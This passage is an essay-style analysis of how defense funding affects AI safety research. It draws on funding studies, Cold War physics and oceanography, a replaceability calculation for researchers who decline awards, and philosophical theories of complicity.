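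If AI researchers were as hard to move to new topics as biologists, AI Forge, with its first-round limit of $1.5 million, would mostly attract people who already work on interpretability, control or robustness. But AI researchers are probably easier to move, because they can use much the same computers and software on a new problem. The NIH figures are a reason to doubt that one modest defense award will greatly change a professor's interests, though they don't show how much money it would take to get a machine learning researcher to change topics.

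Targeted money can still be a good deal for the sponsor. In the published version of *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

### Military reasons for basic research

Applicants for basic research money often have to explain why the military should care. In the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship, officials asked for ambitious "blue sky" research, but also listed "future revolutionary new capabilities for DoD" among their aims. In another basic research call, the Army invited historically Black colleges to study lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and noted that the technology could help aim artillery. Widder and colleagues conclude that the "basic" label lets researchers avoid moral questions while they learn to think about problems as the department does.

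Widder and colleagues have good evidence that officials want military relevance, but not that this changes the research. An applicant could add a paragraph about the battlefield and then run the experiments they had always planned. Widder and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate an argument, and they describe their analysis as indicative. They don't report what proportion of basic research calls ask for military relevance, or compare the calls with what civilian agencies ask for.

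A team can judge how much a military sponsor has influenced its research by comparing its proposal with the one it would send to a civilian sponsor. If only the opening paragraph differs, the sponsor has had little influence. If the team has used aerial photographs instead of images of street signs, or assumed an attacker when it would otherwise have studied accidents, the sponsor has changed the research.

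### Milestones and benchmarks

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Senior academics remembered a small community funded by what one of them called "patient money" from DARPA, which came without required deliverables or a statement of work. Researchers presented small demonstrations, which people judged by whether a machine had ever done such a thing before.

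Benchmarks, standard tests that let researchers compare scores, became dominant in the late 1990s and early 2000s. DARPA made progress on them a key condition of its funding. One interviewee attributed this to Anthony Tether, who became the agency's director in 2001, and summed up his yearly demand as "show me the metrics".

The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether DARPA's use of benchmarks was good for the field. Some regretted that DARPA had stopped funding ideas that didn't score well immediately, and thought this had helped keep neural networks out of favor until 2011. Others said benchmarks had brought people together to exchange ideas and had exposed elegant techniques that didn't work.

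It isn't clear how much of the change DARPA caused. The most striking quotations about its old and new styles come from the same interviewee, and others credited two earlier program managers. Statistical methods were also taking over, and the field had grown too large for everyone to judge each other's work in person. Widder and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the interview study, cite that study as showing that the switch "meaningfully affected" the field. That is plausible, but the interviews are better evidence of how researchers remember the change than of what caused it.

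Signs of this pressure include students dropping a puzzling result because it won't improve the score before the next evaluation, and people focusing on the score rather than the underlying problem, as TrojAI's teams did at first.

Milestones also affect who applies. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a representative sample of US professors what they would do with hypothetical grants of random size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones. Realistic changes, such as making a grant 15% to 30% larger or longer, moved the chance of choosing a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points and had no detectable effect on how much attention professors would pay to accuracy or reliability.

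Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design has more effect on who applies than on what the winners do with the money. Their evidence comes from answers to a hypothetical question about grants with no milestones, so a demanding program manager could well influence the winners' work more. But someone who wants to spend five years on a risky theory of alignment will probably not apply for a twelve-month AI Forge project.

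### Renewals

None of these studies tracks which projects a defense sponsor continued or dropped. The NIH competitions provide some indirect evidence. Myers found that winners moved toward the sponsor's topic but drifted back after four or five years, so a sponsor that wants a lasting change has to keep paying.

Researchers who depend on renewed funding may also start to argue for whatever keeps their work relevant. Watkins and Ohnesorge's review *Science on a Mission* describes a senior administrator at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, a center of Navy-funded research. He promoted burying nuclear waste in the seabed, which would have justified more government money for his research program, and he disputed or ignored evidence that movement of the seafloor might make this unsafe.

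A safety researcher in the same position might notice that they are softening a bad result before a review meeting, or that they have begun to recommend deployment in their papers. They could also ask the program manager which teams the agency dropped in the last round and why. If a team lost its funding after finding that the sponsor's favored approach didn't work, others will learn not to look for such results.

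### Training students

The cost of changing direction that Myers measured is probably much lower for doctoral students than for professors, because students have no established research program to abandon. The stated aims of one defense program, the Vannevar Bush fellowship, include training students "for the defense workforce".

Funding can also change what students learn without anyone intending it. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, studied how American universities taught quantum mechanics. In the 1930s, professors expected students to discuss what the theory meant, including puzzles such as Schrödinger's cat. After the Second World War, student numbers soared, partly because the government wanted more physicists for the Cold War, and professors largely replaced these discussions with calculation.

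To see whether large classes were responsible, Kaiser collected lecture notes from first-year graduate courses in the 1950s. Notes from classes three times larger had roughly a fifth as much material on interpretation, though he warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. He and his assistants then went through about 6,000 homework problems in textbooks from the three decades after the war. In books published while enrollments were rising, only around 10% of the problems asked for a written discussion, compared with almost 50% in books published soon after enrollments collapsed.

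Professors stopped discussing Schrödinger's cat because they had too many students to examine and needed questions that were easy to mark, not because the military told them to. Berkeley denied tenure to Roland Good, a productive physicist interested in the foundations of quantum theory, partly because his subject didn't provide enough manageable thesis problems.

A professor could look for the sponsor's influence in their group's last ten theses. If nearly all the military-funded students improved a known defense against a known attack, while students with other funding asked whether that was the right problem to study, the funding is probably affecting what people learn to think of as research.

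### Did military money distort physics?

Historians have argued since the 1980s about whether defense money changed the direction of physics. Paul Forman started the dispute with his 1987 article *Behind quantum electronics*. He found that defense-related agencies supplied 96% of the money for basic academic physics in 1949. By 1954, four years after Congress created the civilian NSF, their share had risen to 98%. These figures, which Kaiser reports, include the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

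Forman argued that physicists under military sponsorship had only "the illusion of autonomy" (quoted in Wang, *The politics of big science in the Cold War*). They believed they were pursuing fundamental questions, but their patrons had redirected the field toward techniques and devices useful for national security.

Daniel Kevles disagreed. In *Cold war and hot physics*, he argued that physics flourished under defense patronage and became more diverse, as particle physics grew along with electronics and other subjects closer to military needs. Most physicists, he wrote, were happy to contribute to national security. If Kevles is right, physics had no undistorted course for the money to divert it from. Other patrons and needs had influenced what physicists studied before the war, and something else would have done so afterward without the military.

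Each side can explain much of the other's evidence. In the early 1950s, the Office of Naval Research paid for particle accelerators at Stanford, and Robert Hofstadter used one for the electron research that won him a Nobel Prize. According to Wang, when Stanford's physicists planned a much larger machine, they privately preferred the Navy as a sponsor because it gave universities more freedom than the Atomic Energy Commission did. This fits Kevles's view, but Forman could reply that people with an illusion of autonomy would also feel free.

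Later cases are just as ambiguous. Physics Today's *Cold War science* describes the historian Benjamin Wilson's argument that nonlinear optics, now a field of physics, grew out of plans to shoot down missiles with lasers. This could fit either Forman's account of redirection or Kevles's account of diversification.

Kaiser thinks Forman was right about the scale of the money but "one dimensional" about how it worked, because he said too little about what institutions did with it. Kaiser's own evidence on teaching supports this criticism. A researcher can accept Kevles's point that no field has a natural course and still ask which questions lost out.

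### What oceanographers left unstudied

In *Science on a Mission* (2020), historian Naomi Oreskes traces how the US Navy's money affected oceanography, which depended on it heavily. The Navy needed to know the shape of the seafloor and how sound traveled through water, because it was hunting and hiding submarines.

The Navy's priorities led to some excellent science. Rapid temperature changes below the surface interfered with sonar, so the Navy paid oceanographers to study the layer where they occur, which almost everyone else had ignored. That research helped produce an influential model of how deep water circulates. The Navy also paid for Alvin, a submersible designed with underwater warfare and rescue in mind, which scientists later used for basic research.

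Marine biology benefited much less from Navy funding. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin to study giant squid, but sea life was not a priority for the Navy, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. The neglected topics included how the Navy's own technology harmed sea creatures. When oceanographers later wanted to measure ocean warming by sending sound through the water, the public and politicians insisted that they first find out whether the noise would hurt marine mammals, a question scientists had barely studied.

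Watkins and Ohnesorge note that secrecy also slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust moves in large plates, because some of the data supporting it stayed classified.

Many oceanographers later said they had "painted their projects blue", meaning they had pretended their research was useful to the Navy so that it would fund what they already wanted to study. Oreskes argues that they more often painted their projects white, by working on military problems and afterward describing the work as pure science. Some may have wanted to seem trustworthy, and others may have deceived themselves or shared the Navy's anti-communism so fully that its priorities seemed natural. So a grantee's sincere assurance that the sponsor never influenced them is weak evidence of independence.

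The danger for AI researchers is probably smaller than these historical cases suggest. Physicists in 1954 had almost no source of funding besides the military, whereas the Defense Department supplies 29% of the money for academic computer science, and companies and donors also fund safety research. A subject that depends more on defense money could still have the oceanographers' problem.

### Safety questions that sponsors favor and neglect

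Defense sponsors are most likely to pay for safety research that would let the military use AI in more places. They have asked for ways to resist adversarial inputs, guarantee a system's behavior and cope with events that its designers didn't predict. In a 2022 call on autonomous systems, DARPA described trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". AI Forge has added interpretability, control and tests for deception to these topics, and many alignment researchers would study those three whoever funded them.

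They have less reason to pay for research that might lead people to use a system less, or that protects someone other than its operator. Some likely gaps are:

- when a system should refuse an order from its legitimate operator
- how to stop a government from misusing AI that obeys it perfectly
- whether people can really supervise decisions made at machine speed, and what to give up if they can't
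- how errors affect civilians, who don't get to report them to the developer

This list is an inference from what the military needs and from the Navy's neglect of marine life. Nobody appears to have counted how often defense sponsors fund these questions, and there are bound to be exceptions. AI Forge's request for models that stop and ask for guidance shows that DARPA will fund some research on caution when it helps the mission.

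The work the sponsor favors may still be worth doing, but favoring it does harm if the people doing it would otherwise have worked on one of the neglected questions.

### Testing for displacement

Myers's method for studying NIH grants could show whether military funding changes what researchers study. He compared grant winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but who had a worse chance of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Any later difference between the groups was therefore likely to come from the grant. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the sponsor's topic.

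To apply this to AI safety, someone would sort each researcher's papers into topics the sponsor asked for and other safety topics, then compare the years before and after the competition. Suppose the average number of papers per year looked like this:

| | Winners, before | Winners, after | Losers, before | Losers, after | Effect of the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's topics | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 | +2 |
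| Other safety topics | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

Winners wrote three more papers on the sponsor's topics, but unsuccessful applicants also wrote one more, so the award accounts for two of the three. Winners had been writing three papers on other safety topics, and the award reduced that by one, so it displaced some of their other work rather than only expanding their groups.

The comparison could miss displacement that happens before the awards are made. If everyone who applies gives up other work to prepare for the competition, winners and losers will change in the same way and the award will appear to have no effect. The study would need to include similar researchers who never applied. It would also need the rejected proposals and their scores. Myers got his data with help from the NIH, and this study would need similar help from DARPA or Riverside Research.

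Before reading any calls for proposals, the members of a single laboratory can list the projects they would choose if the money came with no conditions, date the list and give it to a colleague outside the group. Two years later they can compare it with the work they did. A difference wouldn't prove that the sponsor was responsible, since plans change for plenty of good reasons. But the list would be more reliable than their memories because they wrote it before the money arrived.

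## Estimating what changes if a researcher declines

When a researcher turns down a defense award, the agency may give it to another team that would do much the same work. In that case, the researcher's decision has less effect than the project does. To estimate the decision's effect, the researcher can compare what would happen if they accepted with what would happen if they declined (the counterfactual).

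### The calculation

Let r be the chance that another team takes the award. Then:

net effect of accepting = (S_you − r × S_other) − (H_you − r × H_other) − A

S is the project's safety benefit, H is the harm it does through military use, and A is the value of the other work the researcher would give up to do it. S and H each have one value for the researcher and another for the likely replacement, because the two teams may differ in skill and care. Putting all three on one scale requires value judgments, so a pacifist and a retired officer could agree on all the facts and still enter different numbers for H.

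Suppose a researcher who accepts a project would produce 10 units of safety benefit and 4 of harm, and would give up other work worth 3. If we ignore what a replacement would do, the net effect of accepting is 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. The table shows how this result changes with the replacement.

| | Easily replaced researcher | Rare specialist | Certain and equal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of replacement (r) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
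| Replacement's safety benefit | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Replacement's harm | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety added by accepting | 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 |
| Harm added by accepting | 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 | 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 | 0 |
| Value of work given up | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Net effect** | **−1.5** | **+2.8** | **−3** |

If someone else would certainly do the same work, that is a reason to decline, although people usually say "someone else will do it" to excuse the harm in a project. In that case, shown in the last column, accepting adds neither harm nor safety benefit, and the researcher still gives up other work.

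The specialist gains more by accepting, but also adds eight times as much harm as the easily replaced researcher. If the project caused 8 units of harm instead of 4, regardless of who did it, the specialist's net effect would fall to −0.4.

A high chance of replacement can favor accepting if the replacement would do more harm than good. Suppose the only other bidder would do 2 units of good and 6 of harm, and has a 90% chance of taking the award if the researcher declines. Accepting then prevents an expected net harm of 0.9 × (6 − 2) = 3.6 units, which could justify taking an award that would otherwise be a poor use of the researcher's time.

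### How replaceable researchers are

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have argued about replaceability for more than a decade. The philosopher William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagined a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one a week. MacAskill argued that taking a lucrative job and donating most of the salary could be the better choice, even in a "morally controversial" industry such as arms, because someone else would do the harm anyway but probably wouldn't donate the money.

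This argument doesn't work nearly as well for a safety researcher. MacAskill's donor does harm through the job and good through the donations, and someone else who took the job would do the harm without making the donations. In a defense research project, the benefit and the harm usually come from the same results, so a replacement who produces those results will produce both.

80,000 Hours, a careers organization that came out of MacAskill's movement, had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was close to zero. Its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) retreated from that idea. The organization had found people using it to dismiss both the harm done by a job and the good done by working for an excellent nonprofit. But employers sometimes can't fill a post at all, and their first choice may be much better than their second.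 The organization apologized for putting some people off useful jobs.

Whoever replaces a researcher also leaves a gap elsewhere, which someone else may fill, and so on down a chain. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the "Iteration Effect". The formula above includes only the first link. Including the next one means adding r times the value of the work that the replacement team would give up.

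Counting the work a replacement team would give up can reverse the answer. If the team replacing the easily replaced researcher would give up work worth 3 units, accepting saves 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 units, and the net effect rises from −1.5 to +1.2. If that work is worth only 1 unit, the net effect is still negative, at −0.6. Declining may also displace someone, because a researcher who turns down defense money and wins a place on a foundation's short list may push another safety researcher off it.

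Nobody can know r precisely, but a researcher can narrow it down by asking how many fundable proposals the sponsor turned away last time, whether it left any awards unfilled, and how many other groups have published on the problem. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, and a program manager might answer the same question about an award.

A researcher can then calculate the value of r at which the answer changes. With the table's other numbers and ignoring the longer chain, the easily replaced researcher should accept if r is below 0.6 and decline if it is higher. For the specialist, accepting is better at any value of r, because the replacement would do the same harm and produce half the benefit. The specialist therefore doesn't need to estimate r and can work on a better estimate of the harm.

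### Where refused money goes

Money is fungible to the extent that refusing or supplying a sum in one place only moves money around, without changing the total spent on each purpose. This can happen within a program, between lines of the defense budget, and inside the researcher's own laboratory.

When a researcher declines funding, the program manager can usually fund the next proposal instead. This is easy when there are more applicants than the program can fund, as there were for missile-defense research in the 1980s. AI Forge has also attracted many institutions, so an ordinary team that withdrew would probably be easy to replace. The manager might choose a project on a different question, in which case S_other and H_other should describe that project.

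Moving money between budget lines is harder. Congress appropriates money for particular accounts, and the Defense Department needs the consent of congressional committees for larger transfers, so money from a refused basic research grant is unlikely to go to missiles that year. Over several years, officials can request less for one line and more for another. The Army's decision to request nothing for its three AI lines in 2027 shows that outsiders will struggle to trace these shifts.

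If a foundation pays for robustness research that the Defense Department would otherwise have bought, the department gets the published results and can spend its own money on something else. A researcher who does the same work with civilian money may therefore deprive the military of little.

An award can free a research group's other money. Suppose a group has $600,000 from a foundation and spends $200,000 of it on an engineer. A defense award then covers the engineer's salary for work on adversarial patches, and the group uses the freed $200,000 to study how to stop governments misusing obedient AI. On paper, the defense money pays for the patch work, but the award also adds the misuse study and ends whatever the engineer did before. This is the closest a researcher comes to MacAskill's donor, since a replacement team might not use its freed money as well.

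Money may not always move like this, because grants have rules on what they can pay for and the foundation may want its engineer back. But laboratories do use one grant to cover for another. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) studied laboratories whose NIH grants lapsed for a while before renewal. From three months before the delay to a year after it, these laboratories cut spending by 50%, mostly by paying staff less. The cuts to staff payments were smaller where scientists had other grants.

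Awards also support more than the project itself, and may help maintain buildings where colleagues who object to defense money work. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, notes that the government pays universities a percentage on top of direct research costs for infrastructure, equipment and laboratory space.

### Whether grants attract or displace other money

The evidence mostly suggests that federal grants attract other funding rather than replace it, so a researcher who declines one might not find the money elsewhere. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, followed 3,460 science fields at 266 US universities from 2010 to 2014. When a field's federal funding rose by 1%, its industry funding rose by 0.47%, nonprofit funding by 0.41% and state and local funding by 0.22%.

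These effects are small in dollar terms because the federal government paid for 63% of the research, while each of the other three sources paid for 5% to 6%. An extra federal dollar was associated with about 10 cents more from the other three combined. Lanahan and colleagues don't claim that the federal money caused the increase. A department that hires a star researcher, for example, may attract every kind of funder at once.

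*Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* estimates that each federal dollar causes an additional 33 cents in non-federal funding. It suggests that other funders may treat a successful federal application as a sign of quality. A defense award could send the same signal about a young AI safety group, although it might deter some philanthropists.

Defense research spending also seems to lead companies to spend more on research. In *The intellectual spoils of war?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) studied data on industries in rich countries and on French firms, using changes in defense research budgets to isolate the effect of government funding. They found that a 10% increase in government-financed research and development led to a 5% or 6% increase in privately funded work. Because they studied companies, an academic can infer little from the result about the next grant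 application, but it does suggest that a large military program in AI robustness would attract private money to the subject.

In the formula, any money your team attracts increases both S_you and H_you. A replacement team would attract some of it too, so only the difference between the teams matters.

There is less agreement on how long missing a grant hurts a researcher. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared scientists who narrowly won NIH funding with those who narrowly missed it. The near misses received an average of $0.29 million less from the NIH over the first five years, but the gap disappeared in the next five. In the Netherlands, by contrast, early-career winners later attracted more funding than near misses, according to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. Unlike the near misses in both studies, someone who declines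 an award chooses to go without the money, so they can at least plan for the loss, and they keep the evidence that a panel wanted to fund them.

### Testing the argument for AICRAFT

The case for AICRAFT combined AE Studio's prediction that nobody else would test the ideas with a supporter's prediction that the Defense Department would build AI regardless. These predictions imply r = 0 for the safety benefit and r = 1 for the harm, so with the table's numbers, a project would add all 10 units of benefit and no harm.

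One project can't have both values. If nobody else would test an idea, the military wouldn't get the results from anyone else either, so whatever those results contribute to weapons counts in full. Weapons programs that would continue whether the researcher accepts or declines cancel out of the comparison. A two-week pilot may well contribute next to nothing to weapons, as the supporter could say, but that is a claim about the size of H and needs evidence about the particular pilot.

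A better version of the argument is that the work makes H negative, because if the military is going to field AI anyway, more reliable AI might kill fewer people by accident. This depends on whether unreliability would otherwise have kept the system out of use. AE Studio's case for military demand assumed that it would. If so, alignment research removes an obstacle to deployment, and the harm from deployment counts against the research. AE Studio's assumption therefore conflicts with the supporter's prediction that the military will field AI anyway. Hegseth's tolerance of "imperfect alignment" makes the supporter's prediction look more likely.

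If an individual applicant declined, AE Studio could presumably give the place to someone with a different idea, so the chance of replacement was probably close to 1, even if nobody else would ever have tested the applicant's idea. A was close to 0 because a pilot took so little of the researcher's time. The effect of declining therefore depended on whether the applicant's idea was better than the one that would replace it, or more useful for weapons.

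### Glover on "it makes no difference"

In a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (translated into Polish as Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that declining a job changes nothing because someone else will do it. His main example is a scientist who wishes his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but takes a job doing it on those grounds. A hired killer could use the same excuse, but Glover thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges actions by their consequences.

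Glover separates the argument that someone else would do the work anyway from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still lose their entire lunches. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to a whole lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

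The principle applies to research that many people build together. If 100 papers make a weapon's vision system noticeably harder to fool, none of the authors should enter 0 for H merely because nobody could detect the effect of one paper. But the principle doesn't answer the scientist who says he will be replaced, because if he is right, someone else will do the same work when he declines.

Asking "What if everyone did that?" does not help much either. Glover draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how fully one describes the act. It would be terrible if every biologist worked on chemical weapons, but if biologists did so only where an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, the result would be the same as if they had refused.

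Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who cares about the public good will probably find more useful work elsewhere than an indifferent rival would, so it is better for the rival to make the weapons. In the longer version of the formula, A is therefore likely to be greater than the value of the work the replacement gives up. A refusal on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among the scientist's colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such research without seeming hypocritical. Someone who takes the job planning to work slowly has to keep up a deception for years and may become less honest in general.

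Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might have good enough reasons to accept. But Glover isn't persuaded by people who would refuse regardless, to avoid taking part in wrongdoing themselves, even if refusing leaves other people worse off.

### What happens when many people refuse

The formula treats r as fixed, but r depends on what other researchers do. Suppose ten teams could do the work and the agency has four awards. After six refusals, four teams remain, so the agency can still make all four awards. Each further refusal leaves one more award unfilled. Glover calls this kind of sharp boundary an absolute threshold. A researcher who doesn't know how many others will refuse should allow for some chance of being the seventh to refuse. Earlier refusals may also have some effect if each pushes the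 agency toward a weaker team.

AI companies faced a similar situation in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter of support, arguing that the department was exploiting each company's fear that another would give in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had the same limits. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) suggested that these shared limits could make Anthropic harder to replace.

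OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon that same day, hours after the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). The employees' letter had nearly 900 signatures by March 10 (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI had already replaced Anthropic by then.

The companies' terms differed, though. OpenAI said its contract had more safeguards than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Google then signed a contract that legal experts considered more permissive than OpenAI's, because it obliges Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Even when someone who declines is certain to be replaced, it therefore matters who the replacement is. These companies were selling finished products that could substitute for one another, so their example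 is a poor guide to how quickly an agency could replace a specialized research team.

### Precedent and influence

A refusal can matter for years even if it doesn't stop the project. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recalls that Google gave up its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018. Maven continued with other contractors, but Google promised not to develop AI for weapons and left that promise on its website until February 2025.

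The precedent set at Google in 2018 didn't make the next refusal any easier. The company signed its new contract in 2026 despite objections from about 1,000 employees. By then several competitors had accepted similar terms. A former employee who had resigned over Maven also blamed layoffs for the outcome, and said Google had closed the internal mailing lists and social network that people once used to organize.

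Accepting military funding also sets precedents. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that contracts with few limits could become normal and be hard to tighten once models are more capable. A university that accepts a publication veto on a harmless project may find it harder to refuse one on the next project.

Researchers who decline also lose whatever influence they would have had over the project. An insider might persuade a sponsor to test for harm to civilians, or to publish a failure. But researchers can easily overestimate this influence. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had tried for two months to prevent the 2026 contract. MacAskill also warns that people who enter a profession to do good may gradually adopt their colleagues' values. Outside pressure sometimes works better. After customers boycotted ChatGPT and staff objected, Altman apologized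 for OpenAI's "sloppy" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

Before counting influence as a benefit, a researcher can write down one decision they expect to change, such as which test determines whether a system is ready for use, and find out from the program manager who makes that decision. If it is made by a board the researcher will never meet, they should leave influence out of their estimate.

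## Judging responsibility for later use in weapons

A researcher who accepts defense money may share some of the blame if the military later misuses the results. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes a trojan that makes a classifier mistake soldiers with a military patch for civilians. Even for this trojan, it is hard to say how much of the blame a researcher would share.

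Suppose a researcher finds and removes the trojan, so the classifier again recognizes people with the patch as soldiers. If the classifier is used to guard the gate of a base, the researcher has protected the people inside. If it is used to select targets, the researcher has helped someone kill soldiers whom the trojan would have hidden. The same detector might also find a trojan that labels farmers in a certain kind of scarf as soldiers, and removing that one could save civilians.

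IARPA doesn't say what the classifier is for, and a researcher who works on trojans in general may never find out where their detector is used. So it seems fairest to judge researchers by what they could have expected when they did the work.

### What theories of complicity count

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin argue that a person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aims or joining in the act. It is enough to contribute knowingly. They make the degree of blame depend on four factors:

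- **Badness:** how wrong the final act is.
- **Responsibility:** whether the contributor acted freely, and knew or should have known both that they were contributing and that the act was wrong.
- **Contribution:** mainly how essential it was, how close it came to the final act in the chain of causes, and whether anyone could reverse it.
- **Shared purpose:** how far the contributor wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

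An online explainer, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the relationship as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. An engineer who freely and knowingly makes a contribution of 0.3 to the worst possible wrong, without wanting it, gets a blame score of 0.3. If the engineer also half wants the result, the score rises to 0.8. If someone forced the engineer to do it, responsibility is 0 and so is the blame. Nobody can measure these factors so precisely, but the formula shows that disowning the military's aims removes only part of the blame. Taken literally, it also implies, oddly, that approving of a petty wrong adds as much blame as approving of a massacre, because badness doesn't appear in the second half of the formula.

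Lepora and Goodin judge how essential a contribution is by considering the different ways the wrong could happen. They weight each by its probability and ask in what share of them the contribution would be necessary. Suppose an arms company might protect its targeting system from adversarial patches with your method (a 50% chance), a rival's method (30%) or extra training data (20%). Your work is necessary only in the first case, so its share is 0.5. The chance that someone else would have stepped in reduces your blame but doesn't cancel it. Similarly, a backup assassin is complicit even if the first assassin's gun works, because it might have jammed.

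The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can be accountable even when they make no difference to the outcome. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave, his main example was the Allied firebombing of Dresden. About 1,000 planes took part, and 999 would have killed just as many people, so every crew member could truthfully say that staying home would have changed nothing. Kutz still holds them accountable because they intentionally took part in what the group did.

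Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about what an accomplice must intend or know. Some hold that accomplices must want the crime to succeed, as the American judge Learned Hand did in 1938, while others think it is enough to know that they are helping, as Bazargan-Forward (2017) explains in *Complicity*. Many researchers on defense awards can see that a sponsor might misuse their work, and they hope it won't. They would not be accomplices under Hand's test, but they might be under Lepora and Goodin's.

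### A theorem, a tool and a targeting system

Consider three people who work on robustness. A mathematician publishes a theorem that proves a limit on how much a small change to an image can alter a neural network's output. A programmer adds new attacks to an open library, like the one DARPA supported through GARD, for testing defenses. An engineer installs a classifier that resists adversarial patches in the targeting system of an armed drone.

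| | Published theorem | Open testing tool | Defense fitted to a targeting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can foresee military use in general | May know that the military uses the tool | Knows the weapon and usually the buyer |
| Causal closeness | Many other people's decisions come in between | Developers still have to build and fix a system | Mainly the commander's and operator's decisions remain |
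| How essential | Hardly ever necessary for a particular strike | Seldom, since other tools exist | Possibly decisive when the target carries a patch |
| Shared purpose | Usually none | Depends on why the programmer contributed | Wants the weapon to work, if not every use of it |
| Wrongness of the final act | Impossible to predict | Hard to predict | Partly predictable from the buyer's conduct |

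Mathematicians have the best excuse when their work is later used in weapons, though it isn't perfect. Leinster (2020), in *The Lie of "It's Just Math"*, quotes the mathematician Jade Master's warning to colleagues who take military money, "Your math is not too abstract to be useful." Master is probably right that some military use is foreseeable, but foreseeing some use is very different from knowing about a particular wrong. An astrophysicist interviewed for Columbia Magazine's *Star Wars* said that the military can take whatever it wants from a published paper, and called scientists "curiously complicit" for that reason.

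Other people's later decisions don't excuse the mathematician. Bazargan-Forward compares asking a friend to commit a murder, with a 60% chance that the friend will do it, to building a killing machine that works 60% of the time. He sees no difference in the basis for blame. But the chance of any particular wrong following from the theorem is tiny, which helps the mathematician's case.

Before DARPA handed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, a volunteer programmer working on them might have assumed that most users were academics. A new contributor has to count the military among the users. Although an open release lets a hospital use the code, it also means the programmer can't take the code back from an army that misuses it. Lepora and Goodin treat this irreversibility as significant.

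The engineer may be complicit even if they only built what the contract specified. Lepora and Goodin consider two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one who helps plan the project and one who does a technical job purely for pay, and regard both as complicit despite their very different roles. But if the drone strikes only legitimate targets, the engineer hasn't contributed to a wrong, and a drone with a classifier that is harder to fool may kill fewer people by mistake. The engineer's responsibility therefore depends far more than the mathematician's on who is buying the weapon.

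The theories also differ on whether taking the money matters in itself. For Lepora and Goodin, a theorem contributes the same amount to a weapon whether the Army or the NSF paid for it, and the grant matters mainly as evidence of what the mathematician knew and wanted. For Kutz, accepting an award could itself be a way of joining the military's project, though it isn't obvious that accepting a basic research grant is enough. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* leaves open a somewhat similar case, in which a reporter travels with a military unit that kills a civilian.

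Master would say the grant contributes something even if the theorem proves useless, because the Defense Department also wants access to the mathematical community. That is a reasonable objection to military funding, but it has little to do with blame for any particular weapon.

### George and the keener rival

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams imagines George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he declines, the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

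A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's well-being, would apparently tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. The replacement calculation would give the same answer. Williams objects that this ignores a person's integrity and the idea that each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do ourselves. By that idea, if George refuses and his rival develops a new nerve gas, the rival is specially responsible for it.

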